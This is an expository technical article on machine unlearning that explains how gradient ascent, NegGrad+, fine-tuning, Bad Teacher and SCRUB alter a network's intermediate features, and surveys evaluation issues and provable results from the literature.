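# Over-unlearning: how gradient ascent, fine-tuning and distillation methods change a network's intermediate layers

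## What unlearning aims at, and what counts as too much of it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most practical methods are approximate. They may leave traces of the data in the network, or they may disturb parts of the network that the data had little effect on. Researchers call this disturbance over-unlearning, although they use the word for several different things.

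### Why data has to come out of a trained network

The best-known reason is legal. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets individuals demand, with some exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often write as if this right also covers any model trained on that data, but this is still in dispute, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Regulators have moved some way towards the broader interpretation. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), lists the remedies open to national authorities, which range from fines to deletion of the whole dataset or the model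 itself. The choice depends partly on whether the developer could retrain.

Other reasons for unlearning have little to do with privacy. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) mentions licensing problems and errors discovered after training. An attacker may also have poisoned the data. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) cites the child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a very large public image dataset. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses removing knowledge that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, or break into computers.

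Training spreads the effect of each example across a network's weights and mixes it with the effects of all the others, so a developer cannot find one example in the network and delete it. The developer can instead delete the example from the dataset and train a new network on the rest. Retraining is the standard for correct forgetting because an example left out of training cannot have shaped the new network.

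Retraining a large model takes a lot of time and hardware, and it would have to be repeated as new deletion requests arrived. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a figure of 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors for GPT-3, which was already an old language model by then. Developers told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that retraining to erase personal data would be impractical or infeasible, according to the regulator's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Civil society groups answered that a model is unlawful if its developer can't honour people's rights.

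The forget set is the examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both. The retrained model is trained from scratch with the same procedure on the retain set alone. The unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original model. Gradient ascent raises the network's error on the forget set, fine-tuning trains the network further on the retain set, and the distillation methods Bad Teacher and SCRUB use the outputs of other networks to guide its training.

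Matching the retrained model is a narrower goal than forgetting in the everyday sense. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with a score for how far a network memorised an example:

memorisation = Pr(correct label, trained with the example) − Pr(correct label, trained without it)

A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, because only a network trained on it would classify it as a chair. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero, because a network can recognise it after learning from other cat photographs. Forgetting the ordinary photograph should therefore barely change the network's answers, and a method that makes the network fail on it has unlearned too much.

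Class unlearning removes every example of one class, while sample unlearning removes individual examples drawn from many classes. A network retrained without any cats never answers "cat", so zero accuracy on the forgotten class is the correct result of class unlearning. In the class-unlearning experiments in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026), a retrained model scored 0.00% on the forgotten class. A network retrained without 500 photographs scattered over all the classes would still classify most of them correctly, so zero accuracy on those photographs would be a clear sign that unlearning had gone too far.

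Retraining on the retain set is a poor standard for removing hazardous knowledge. Someone who wants a model to lose a capability wants the whole concept gone, including whatever the model could learn about it from documents outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for that goal and calling the removal of specific examples "untraining". The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every instance of the concept. Otherwise, the developer may want the model to change more than retraining on the retain set would change it.

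### Layers and features

A small classifier might sort colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks, as in the standard test dataset CIFAR-10. Each photograph enters as 3,072 numbers. The first layer slides small filters across it and outputs new numbers, which are large wherever a filter finds a pattern such as an edge between dark and light. The next layer works on those numbers, and so on. The numbers that a layer between input and output computes for a photograph are its intermediate features, or its representation of the photograph. In ResNet-18, a network common in unlearning experiments, the last hidden layer computes 512 features. The final step, the head, only computes a weighted sum of those features for each class score. This can be written as f(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where f(x) is the list of class scores, φ(x) is the list of features and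 W holds the weights.

This arrangement is one reason early layers tend to hold general patterns and late ones class-specific patterns. An edge filter helps to recognise both cats and trucks, so examples from every class lead the first layer to learn such filters. Because the head can only compute weighted sums, training leads the last hidden layer to arrange the photographs so that a weighted sum can tell the classes apart, which in practice puts cats near other cats. These groupings can survive unlearning. When Ha and colleagues plotted the late features of several unlearned networks, images of the forgotten class still sat together, although the networks no longer gave that class as an answer.

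If the cat class is deleted, the network must still detect edges to recognize the other nine classes, so one would expect retraining to produce much the same kinds of early filter and to differ mainly in the late layers. This is a reason to suspect a method that rewrites the early layers of changing too much, but it isn't proof. Dolgova and colleagues prove, for a small artificial network, that deleting an arbitrarily small fraction of the data can lead retraining to a feature that the original model never had. Forgetting therefore sometimes requires a large change, and we can only judge whether a method changed too much by comparing its result with the retrained model.

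### What people mean by over-unlearning

Over-unlearning most literally means excess movement, where the method shifts the network's features further than retraining would. A network can also move away from the original model without getting closer to the retrained one. Dolgova and colleagues call this off-target change and contrast it with feature persistence, where the unlearned model stays close to the original.

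Ha and colleagues use "over-unlearning" for damage to a network's performance on retained examples that resemble the forget set. For example, a network might start to misclassify dogs after unlearning cats. To measure this damage, they move forget-set images slightly towards the boundary with another class and compare the unlearned model's probabilities on these images with the original model's, after removing the forgotten class and rescaling the others. Retraining without cats might also change the probabilities a network gives for a cat-like dog, and because the baseline is the original model, the measure would count that change as damage too.

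Hu and colleagues used "over-unlearning" in an older, security-related sense, to mean deliberate abuse of deletion requests. A user of a cloud service submits doctored images for deletion, either blended with material from another task or with pixels altered to push them towards a decision boundary. Because the images are doctored, the service's ordinary unlearning method removes more from the model than it should.

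To judge whether the standard methods change a network more than forgetting requires, we have to look at excess movement and off-target change. These could harm the network's performance on the dogs, but experiments have to test whether they do.

### On a line, and in a plane

If the original model is at 0 on a line and the retrained model is at 10, an unlearned model at 4 has moved too little (under-unlearning), and one at 16 has moved too far. A second axis represents changes unrelated to the step from original to retrained.

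| Position of unlearned model | Distance moved | Distance left to retrained model | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | nothing done |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 6 | too little |
| (16, 0) | 16 | 6 | too far |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 14.1 | right distance, wrong direction |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 10 | all the required change, plus as much again sideways |

The models at 4 and at 16 are equally far from the target, so we can't distinguish too little unlearning from too much using only the distance to the retrained model. The distance from the original model isn't enough either, because the model at (0, 10) moved exactly as far as retraining would have moved it but ended further from the retrained model than it began.

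The general rule is the law of cosines. Write r for the distance between original and retrained model, u for the distance that the method moved the network, θ for the angle between those two movements and d for the distance left over:

d² = r² + u² − 2ru cos θ

Leaving the original model unchanged gives the baseline, d = r. A method improves on this only if 0 < u < 2r cos θ. When θ is 0°, a method can move nearly twice the right distance and still beat the baseline. At 60° it must move less than r, and at 90° any movement increases d.

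Yong and colleagues computed this angle for real features, which have hundreds of dimensions, in a ResNet-18 after unlearning one class of CIFAR-10. They averaged the last hidden layer's features over a set of images, then calculated the cosine between the shift from the original to the unlearned model and the shift from the original to the retrained model. For SCRUB, the cosine was 0.925 on the forget set, meaning the two shifts had nearly the same direction. On the retain set it was −0.280, an angle of about 106 degrees.

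They also measured the overall similarity of the networks' features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. On the forget set, SCRUB's similarity to the retrained models was 0.517, compared with 0.580 for the original model. So although SCRUB moved the average in nearly the right direction, by CKA it ended up less like a retrained model than the network it started from. The 0.925 also probably overstates SCRUB's agreement with retraining. Both shifts start from the original model's average for the forgotten class, and any two networks that move away from that point will tend to share part of their direction.

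### Retraining twice gives two different networks

The −0.280 on retained images needs a separate caution. Yong and colleagues held back one properly retrained model as a control, and its cosine on those images was only 0.543, so even retrained models don't move in very similar directions.

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different features. Yong and colleagues trained ten models on the retain set with different random seeds and compared them in pairs. The CKA scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 on the forget set and from 0.91 to 0.94 on the retain set. Retrained models therefore form a cloud of points in the plane, and an unlearned model may be no further from one retrained model than another retrained model would be. The original model scored 0.580 on the forget set, well outside the reference range,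 so it did have something to forget. On the retain set it scored 0.916, just inside the range. At least by this score, its features for retained images were already about as close to a retrained model's as those of another retrained model, so an unlearning method had little room to improve them and could make them much worse.

The formal definition allows for the cloud. Triantafillou and colleagues give the version from 2021 by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, which requires that for every set R of possible models

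Pr(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(unlearned model in R) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε and δ both at zero, unlearning and retraining produce any given network with the same probability. Nothing in the definition asks an unlearned model to equal a particular retrained one. Dolgova and colleagues follow the same logic when they compare groups of 20 runs, since a feature that turns up in one run need not recur in the next.

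The starting point varies as well. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times from every resulting model. Accuracy after unlearning typically varied more from one starting model to another than between repeated runs from the same one. It also varied more than the accuracy of retrained models did. With I starting models and J runs from each, the variance of the average result is

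(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to the starting model and σ²_unlearn the variance between repeated runs. Raising J shrinks only the second term. Many published comparisons nonetheless use one original model and repeat the unlearning.

Even the order of the training data can affect the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same procedure to unlearn one of the datasets. The models diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20% between orders. For a simple linear model, they prove that the gap between two models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps, so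 after enough steps they cannot both match the same retrained model. The argument applies to methods that use only the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent, and not to fine-tuning, Bad Teacher or SCRUB, which use retained data.

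## How the standard methods act on the layers

Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning, Bad Teacher and SCRUB all change a network the way ordinary training does. A loss function turns the network's outputs on a batch of images into a single number. The gradient measures how fast that number rises as each weight grows, and each step moves all the weights a little along the gradient or against it. The five methods differ mainly in the loss and the images they compute it on. All five losses depend on the hidden layers only through the network's output, so we have to work backwards from the output to find out what happens in those layers.

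### The five losses

Here w denotes the weights, η the learning rate (which sets the step length), y an image's true class and p the network's class probabilities. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p_y, which is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability close to one.

Gradient ascent, also called NegGrad, takes steps that raise this loss on the forget set:

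w ← w + η ∇(mean ℓ over a batch of the forget set)

Fine-tuning takes ordinary training steps on the retain set and never uses the forget set:

w ← w − η ∇(mean ℓ over a batch of the retain set)

In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) describe fine-tuning as relying on catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it learned from examples it no longer sees.

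NegGrad+ combines the two. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed it as a stronger baseline than plain gradient ascent. It takes ordinary descent steps on

L = β · (mean ℓ over the retain set) − (1 − β) · (mean ℓ over the forget set)

where β lies between 0 and 1. They set β to 0.95 for a training set of 500 images and to 0.9999 for larger ones, and they warn that small values quickly make the training explode.

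Bad Teacher and SCRUB use distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). In both methods the student starts as a copy of the original model. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k), which is zero when the student's probabilities p equal the teacher's probabilities q and positive otherwise.

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, introduced Bad Teacher. It has two teachers, the original model with probabilities t and a network with random, untrained weights with probabilities q:

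L = KL(q‖p) for a forget-set image, KL(t‖p) for a retained image

An untrained network assigns roughly equal probability to every class, so on CIFAR-10 the student learns to give each class about 10% on forget-set images. Chundawat and colleagues trained the student with one pass through the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set.

SCRUB, which also comes from Kurmanji and colleagues, has the original model as its only teacher. The student moves away from it on the forget set and stays near it on the retain set:

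L = α · (mean KL(t‖p) over the retain set) + γ · (mean ℓ over the retain set) − (mean KL(t‖p) over the forget set)

When Kurmanji and colleagues optimised the forget and retain terms together, the loss oscillated, so SCRUB alternates between "max-steps" and "min-steps". A max-step is an epoch on the forget set that raises the divergence, w ← w + η ∇KL(t‖p). A min-step is an epoch on the retain set that lowers the two retain terms. After a few rounds the max-steps stop, and further min-steps repair the damage to the network's performance on retained images. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and decays during training. An optional rewinding step at the end selects an earlier checkpoint.

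Each max-step or min-step is an epoch, so the two kinds of step contain very different numbers of weight updates. Kurmanji and colleagues used two max-steps with batches of 512 and three min-steps with batches of 128 to unlearn one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. With 4,000 images to forget and 36,000 to retain, the max-steps made 16 updates away from the original model, and the min-steps made about 850 updates on retained images.

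### The push on the class scores

A network turns its class scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If we substitute this into the cross-entropy, we get ℓ = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), and differentiating gives

∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The same calculation for the divergence gives ∂KL(q‖p)/∂z_k = p_k − q_k. In both cases the gradient is simply the difference between the network's probabilities and a set of target probabilities. The table lists the resulting push on each score, meaning the direction and strength with which a step moves it. A positive push raises the score.

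| Method | Push on a forget-set image | Push on a retained image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | p_k − y_k | none |
| NegGrad+ | (1 − β)(p_k − y_k) | β(y_k − p_k) |
| Fine-tuning | none | y_k − p_k |
| Bad Teacher | q_k − p_k | t_k − p_k |
| SCRUB | p_k − t_k | α(t_k − p_k) + γ(y_k − p_k) |

For example, a network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might originally give a cat photograph in the forget set the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Gradient ascent pushes the cat score down by 0.02 and the other two up by 0.01 each. This first push is weak because the loss is almost flat where the network already fits an image well. The downward push equals one minus the cat probability, so it grows to 0.5 when that probability falls to 0.5 and to 0.99 when it falls to 0.01, and it never fades. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression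 for language models and points out that the loss has no stationary point, so no setting of the weights stops the steps.

Bad Teacher does the opposite, starting with a strong push that shrinks to zero as the student comes to match the teacher. If the untrained teacher gives each class a probability of exactly one third, the first downward push on the cat score is 0.98 − 0.33 = 0.65, more than thirty times as strong as gradient ascent's.

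Fine-tuning doesn't push on the photograph being forgotten. It pushes the dog score up by 0.02 on a retained dog photograph with a probability of 0.98 for "dog", and by 0.001 on one with a probability of 0.999.

For SCRUB, p equals t at the start, so the push on every forget-set image is exactly zero. If something else first lowers the student's cat probability to 0.90, the push is 0.08. At a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.97, which is almost as strong as gradient ascent's and, like it, doesn't fade.

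We can turn these pushes into a timetable by treating the three scores as free numbers and moving them by a tenth of the push at each step:

| Fall in the cat probability | Gradient ascent | Copying a uniform teacher | SCRUB's divergence alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start to 0.90 | about 280 steps | about 20 | about 310, if the student starts at 0.97 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | about 70 | about 40 | about 80 |
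| 0.50 to 0.01 | about 40 | never, stops at 0.33 | about 40 |

In a real network, each step also depends on the sizes of the features and weights, so the absolute numbers mean little. But gradient ascent still follows the same pattern. It appears to have no effect for most of the run, then moves the probability through its whole range in relatively few steps.

The strength of Bad Teacher's first push depends on the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. Chundawat and colleagues set it to 1, while Kurmanji and colleagues used 4 in their implementation. At 4, the student's probabilities in the example flatten to (0.61, 0.19, 0.19). The first push then drops from 0.65 to about 0.07, unless the implementation multiplies the loss to compensate, as many do.

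### What sets SCRUB moving

SCRUB's pseudocode begins with a max-step, when the student and teacher are still identical and the gradient of the divergence between them is zero. In exact arithmetic, with nothing else changing them, the student's weights would stay the same for the whole epoch. Kurmanji and colleagues do not explain what makes the weights start to change.

The cross-entropy term in the first min-step can't be the whole explanation, although it can change the student before the second max-step. The error on the forget set also rose when Kurmanji and colleagues ran max-steps alone and, in a separate test, when they left out the cross-entropy term.

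Weight decay is a more likely cause. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update regardless of the loss, and Kurmanji and colleagues used it in all their SCRUB runs. Some of the runs also used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. Common implementations of Adam add weight decay to the gradient before this division, so even a tiny decay term can produce a full-sized first step. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features, could have the same effect. It uses the current batch's mean and variance during training and stored averages otherwise. If the student runs in training mode and the teacher doesn't, as is common in distillation, their outputs differ from the first batch onward, even though they start with equal weights.

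Even a small difference between the student's and the teacher's weights, whatever its source, is enough for gradient ascent to increase the divergence. Near the starting point, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the difference in weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs depend on the weights. Each gradient ascent step on the divergence multiplies the part of δ along each eigenvector of F by 1 + ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. The difference therefore grows exponentially at first, and fastest in the directions that affect the outputs most.

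The divergence term also doesn't use the true label. If the first disturbance raises the cat probability from 0.98 to 0.99, a max-step pushes it higher still, but with a force of at most 0.02. Forgetting starts only if the disturbance makes the student less confident. Weight decay probably does this, because smaller weights in the head bring the scores closer together.

### From the scores back to the hidden layer

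The simplest network with a hidden layer computes

h = relu(Vx) and z = Wᵀh

where x is the list of pixel values, V holds the first layer's weights and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The features are h, and W is the head. Let u be the push on the scores for one image. By the chain rule, a step makes these changes:

- The head changes by η h uᵀ.
- The push on the features is s = W u, so feature j receives the sum of the pushes on all the classes, each multiplied by the weight that connects j to that class.
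- Row j of V changes by η s_j x if feature j is active on the image, and stays the same if it isn't.

Suppose one feature responds to fur and has weights of (2, 2, −2) to cat, dog and truck, and another responds to pointed ears and has weights of (3, −1, −1). A method that pushes the cat score down by a and the other two up by a/2 each then pushes the fur feature down by 2a and the ear feature down by 4a. Gradient ascent weakens both features, whereas a network retrained on dogs and trucks alone would have little use for the ear feature but would probably still detect fur.

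The change to V also affects images that are not in the forget set. For another image x′ on which feature j is active, the feature changes by

η s_j (x · x′)

to first order. The more the two images have in common, pixel by pixel, the more of the change carries over. When the fur feature weakens on a dog photograph, the dog score falls and the truck score rises, although no term in gradient ascent's loss refers to dogs. *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) gives this as a general reason why unlearning is difficult in densely connected networks, since the value of one weight may affect the output for every input.

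In a deeper network the same calculation repeats layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming gradient by its own weights, uses the result to change those weights and passes it further back. In a ResNet, shortcut connections also carry the gradient past whole blocks, so it reaches the earliest filters without much weakening. None of the five losses confines the change to the late layers, where one would expect most class-specific information to be. Kurmanji and colleagues compared two methods that do, by freezing everything before the last block and then either fine-tuning that block on the retain set or resetting and retraining it. On one class of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the last block left the error on the forgotten class at 0.03%, while resetting it raised the error to 98.8%. On a dataset of faces, the same reset reached an error of only 4%, so resetting the last block does not reliably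 remove a class even from the network's predictions.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets overlap in the original model's last hidden layer. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between the sets' averages, so a high score means that the sets overlap. They built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores and compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. Every method did worse when the sets overlapped more. This fits the chain-rule account, but the evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues measured the models' outputs after unlearning and not their features.

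### Nothing in the loss mentions the features

All five losses depend on the hidden layers only through the output probabilities, so networks that reach the same outputs in different ways have the same losses. For example, if we double the activation of the fur feature and halve its weights in the head, every probability stays the same, and so does every loss in the table, but a direct comparison of features would show a change.

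This freedom allows too little change as well as too much. Subtracting a large constant from the cat score is enough to stop a network from answering "cat", and it leaves every hidden feature unchanged. The losses therefore permit the surviving groupings that Ha and colleagues plotted. However, gradient steps change the head and the first layer at the same time, the head in proportion to the size of h and the first layer in proportion to the sizes of Wu and x.

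Sample unlearning can't use the shortcut of lowering a class's score. If the forget set holds 50 cat photographs and the retain set holds thousands of others, lowering the cat score would ruin accuracy on the retained cats. To fail on the 50, the network must either find features that separate them from the rest or make errors on many cats, and a network retrained without those 50 would usually do neither.

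The retain terms restrict the hidden layers indirectly, because a feature that retained images depend on can't change much unless the head compensates. But the retain terms of Bad Teacher and SCRUB train the student to match the original model's probabilities, including those that come from the forgotten data. Suppose the original model gives a retained dog photograph a 0.03 probability of being a cat, while a model retrained without cats would give almost zero. Whenever the student's probability drops below 0.03, both methods push it back up, although SCRUB also has a cross-entropy term that pushes it down. A network can match the original probabilities most easily by keeping some of its cat features.

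### Gradient ascent: slow, then very fast

According to the timetable for gradient ascent, forgetting should accelerate as the procedure runs. The result depends mostly on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, and near the end a small change in that product has a large effect. In the example, the cat probability takes about 350 steps to fall to a half and only 40 more to fall to 0.01, so stopping a tenth too late produces a very different network.

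Depth makes this worse. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, v and w, so that an input of 1 gives a score of vw. Once the push has levelled off near its maximum of 1, v changes at a rate of −w and w at a rate of −v. The difference between the weights then grows exponentially, and the score falls at an exponentially growing rate. If training adjusted the score directly, it would fall at a constant rate. In a language model that Yin and colleagues tracked step by step, the loss on retained text rose into the hundreds within roughly ten steps.

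A larger forget set adds steps to each epoch, but it doesn't make each step stronger, because the loss is a mean. At a fixed batch size, one epoch on a 4,000-image class has about forty times as many steps as one on 100 images. A number of epochs that is harmless with a small forget set can therefore destroy the network with a large one.

Careful tuning doesn't seem to fix gradient ascent's poor performance. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on five image datasets and tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and network. Gradient ascent still performed consistently badly, and they recommend replacing it with NegGrad+ as a baseline.

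### Bad Teacher: an early jump

Since Bad Teacher's push is strongest at the first step, most of its effect should come early. An experiment by Kurmanji and colleagues allows a check. They unlearned 10 images of one CIFAR-100 class from a large network, VGG16, and recorded the results after one epoch and after ten:

| | Error on the 10 images | Error on the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0% | 0.5% |
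| Retrained model | 19% | 0.6% |
| Bad Teacher, 1 epoch | 66% | 13.8% |
| Bad Teacher, 10 epochs | 96% | 13.8% |

All of the damage to retained images occurred in the first epoch. By then, the student's error on the forgotten images had already passed the retrained model's. It kept rising with further training because the updates shrink only as the student's probabilities approach the untrained teacher's, not when they match the retrained model's.

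Chundawat and colleagues report much better results. They unlearned pictures of babies from a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 20 broad categories. Accuracy on those pictures fell from 93% to 77%, compared with 82% for a retrained model, and accuracy on retained data hardly changed. Kurmanji and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because no code was available, and their networks, trained without data augmentation, fitted the retain set almost perfectly. Either difference could explain part of the disagreement.

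*RULER* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the hidden layers. It tests a simplified Bad Teacher on a small network for tabular data. This version has a single untrained teacher and uses the true labels instead of the original model on the retain set. When the forget set was 1% of the data, it moved the forgotten records further from the retained ones than any of four other approximate methods did. This is consistent with an early jump, but distance from the retained records doesn't show how far the forgotten ones are from where retraining would have put them.

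The size of the forget set affects Bad Teacher differently from the other methods. Its loss applies to single images, so the forget set's weight depends on its share of the data. If the forget set is one class of a 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set and training also uses 30% of the remaining images, 27% of the images used train the network to match the untrained teacher. With 100 images to forget, the share is 0.7%. The learning rate also matters. Chundawat and colleagues used 0.001 for whole CIFAR classes but 0.0001 for the narrower categories.

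### Fine-tuning: drift, if anything

If the original model already fits the retain set, the fine-tuning gradient is almost zero, and the small updates it produces may even work against forgetting. In sample unlearning, the retained cat images keep raising the cat score, and because the features are shared, they raise it for the forgotten cats as well. The retained images all lower the cat score only in class unlearning, where none of them are cats. The gradient of each image's loss with respect to the cat score then equals the small probability the model still assigns to "cat" for that image.

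Kurmanji and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and the error on the forget set stayed at 0.0% in all their CIFAR-10 experiments, whether they removed a whole class or 100 images. Fine-tuning produced some drift in another of their tests. They swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, trained a ResNet on the result and then unlearned the mislabelled images. The original model confused the two classes on an average of 92 of 200 test images. Fine-tuning reduced this to 79, SCRUB to 20 and retraining to 18.

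Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is a poor method, while Cadet and colleagues, who judged unlearning by a different standard, call it a reliable baseline. Cadet and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data and chose the settings that best matched a retrained model, which would still classify many of the removed images correctly. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs. A high learning rate makes the steps noisy enough to move the network away from its starting point even when the average step is close to zero. They had trained their original models on randomly cropped and flipped images, which probably left more of the retain set to fit. Slow drift should therefore be expected from gentle fine-tuning of a well-fitted network, but not from every use of the method.

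### NegGrad+ and SCRUB: two terms against each other

In NegGrad+ and SCRUB, the forgetting term would diverge on its own, and the retain term limits it. The retain term starts out weak because the network already fits the retained images well, and it grows only once the forgetting term begins to worsen that fit. The network should therefore first move away from the original model and then partly return, and where it ends up should depend on the balance between the two terms.

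In NegGrad+, β sets this balance, but the size of the forget set shifts it. Each term is a mean over its own set, so each forgotten image counts for more when the forget set is smaller. With β at 0.9999 and 40,000 training images, a retained image has about 1,100 times the weight of a forgotten one if the forget set is a class of 4,000, and 25 times if it is a set of 100. With β at 0.95 and 25 of 500 images to forget, the weights are equal. Even a weight of 0.0001 on forgetting can matter at the start, because the retained images then exert very little force. If all the pushes acted on the same parameters in opposite directions, a forget set pushing at full strength would balance a retain set whose average push was 0.0001 of full strength.

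The number of update steps also matters. After five epochs with β at 0.9999, NegGrad+ raised a ResNet-18's error on a forgotten class to 91% on CIFAR-10 but to only 15% on the face dataset. The face dataset has roughly a tenth as many images, so five epochs probably contained far fewer updates, although faces may also be harder to forget for other reasons.

SCRUB alternates between updates on the forget set and updates on the retain set, so its user can balance forgetting against retention by changing the number of each. Kurmanji and colleagues chose separate batch sizes for the two sets for this purpose. In their tests, the error on the forget set dropped again when there were too few max-steps, and training never reached a good compromise without the final run of min-steps. They also describe learning-rate decay as crucial for controlling the oscillation.

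Even with these controls, the same settings can produce quite different results on different networks. Kurmanji and colleagues used SCRUB to unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 images on two kinds of network, with five max-steps, five min-steps and the same batch sizes on both. On All-CNN, a plain convolutional network, the final error on the forgotten images was 29%, close to the retrained model's 26%. On ResNet-18, it was 70%, compared with 30% for the retrained model.

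## What can be proved

The proofs about these methods cover much simpler models than ResNet-18, mostly linear models and networks with one hidden layer. In these cases, researchers can work out the retrained model exactly and check whether a method changes the original model too little, too much or in the wrong direction to match it.

### One ascent step of the right length

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single gradient ascent step can bring a model very close to retraining. They start from an older theorem about ordinary training. A classifier that already separates two classes can keep lowering its logistic loss by making its weights larger, so the weights never stop growing, but their direction settles. It approaches a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem

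minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(θ, x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where θ is the list of weights, N is the network's output and the label y_i is 1 or −1. The product y_i N is the example's margin, which is positive if the classification is right and grows with the network's confidence. At a stationary point the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

- θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇N(θ, x_i), with no λ_i below 0.
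- λ_i is above 0 only for examples with a margin of exactly 1.

The first condition splits the weights into one contribution per training example. In a linear model, the gradient ∇N is the input, so the weights are Σ λ_i y_i x_i. An ascent step on example l moves the weights along −y_l x_l, and a step of the right length removes that example's whole contribution, λ_l y_l x_l.

The remaining weights are close to those of the retrained model only if the other examples' contributions would have been about the same without example l. Melamed and colleagues therefore assume that all inputs have a length near 1 and that any two are almost perpendicular, with an inner product below a small fraction of 1/m, where m is the number of examples. Removing one contribution then barely changes the other margins. Because a linear model has only one margin-maximising solution, they can prove that its unlearned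 weights point in nearly the same direction as the retrained ones.

The guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks is weaker. Even a small step can switch a hidden unit on or off for some retained example, so the proof adds a small correction to each unit's weights to switch it back. It then shows that the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as some approximate KKT point for the retained data. A nonlinear network can have many such points, and retraining might find a different one. For data drawn from two clusters, Melamed and colleagues also prove that the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly with high probability.

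In the linear case, a step of s times the right length leaves (1 − s)λ_l y_l x_l in the weights, and the forgotten example's margin becomes about 1 − s. At s = ½ the margin is about half its original value. At s = 1 it is about 0, as it would be for a point the model was never trained on. At s = 2 it is about −1, so the model is as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. When Melamed and colleagues varied the step size for a two-layer network trained on ten points in 1,000 dimensions, steps far from the right length left the network further from satisfying the KKT conditions for the retained data.

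The right step length depends on λ_l and on the slope of the loss at the example being forgotten. With several examples to forget, each needs its own coefficient, but in practice gradient ascent uses one learning rate for all of them. The assumption about the data also requires inner products so small that the inputs must be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than input dimensions. CIFAR-10 can't meet this condition because it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

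### How fast repeated ascent runs away

In practice, gradient ascent takes many steps without knowing where to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, compare its speed with that of their own method for language models, negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO minimises

(2/b) · mean log(1 + (p/p₀)^b)

over the forget set, where p is the probability the model now gives the forgotten answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it and b is a positive setting. Its gradient equals gradient ascent's multiplied by 2p^b/(p^b + p₀^b). This weight is 1 at the start and fades to zero as the model forgets.

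The theorem covers logistic regression with no more forget examples than input dimensions, where those examples are nearly perpendicular to each other. Under gradient ascent, the change in the model's scores on the forget set grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The proof depends on how fast each method lowers an example's score once its probability is low. Gradient ascent lowers the score at a constant rate, so a fall of 10 takes about 10 units of time. Under NPO with b = 1, the rate shrinks in proportion to the probability, so the same fall takes on the order of 10,000 units.

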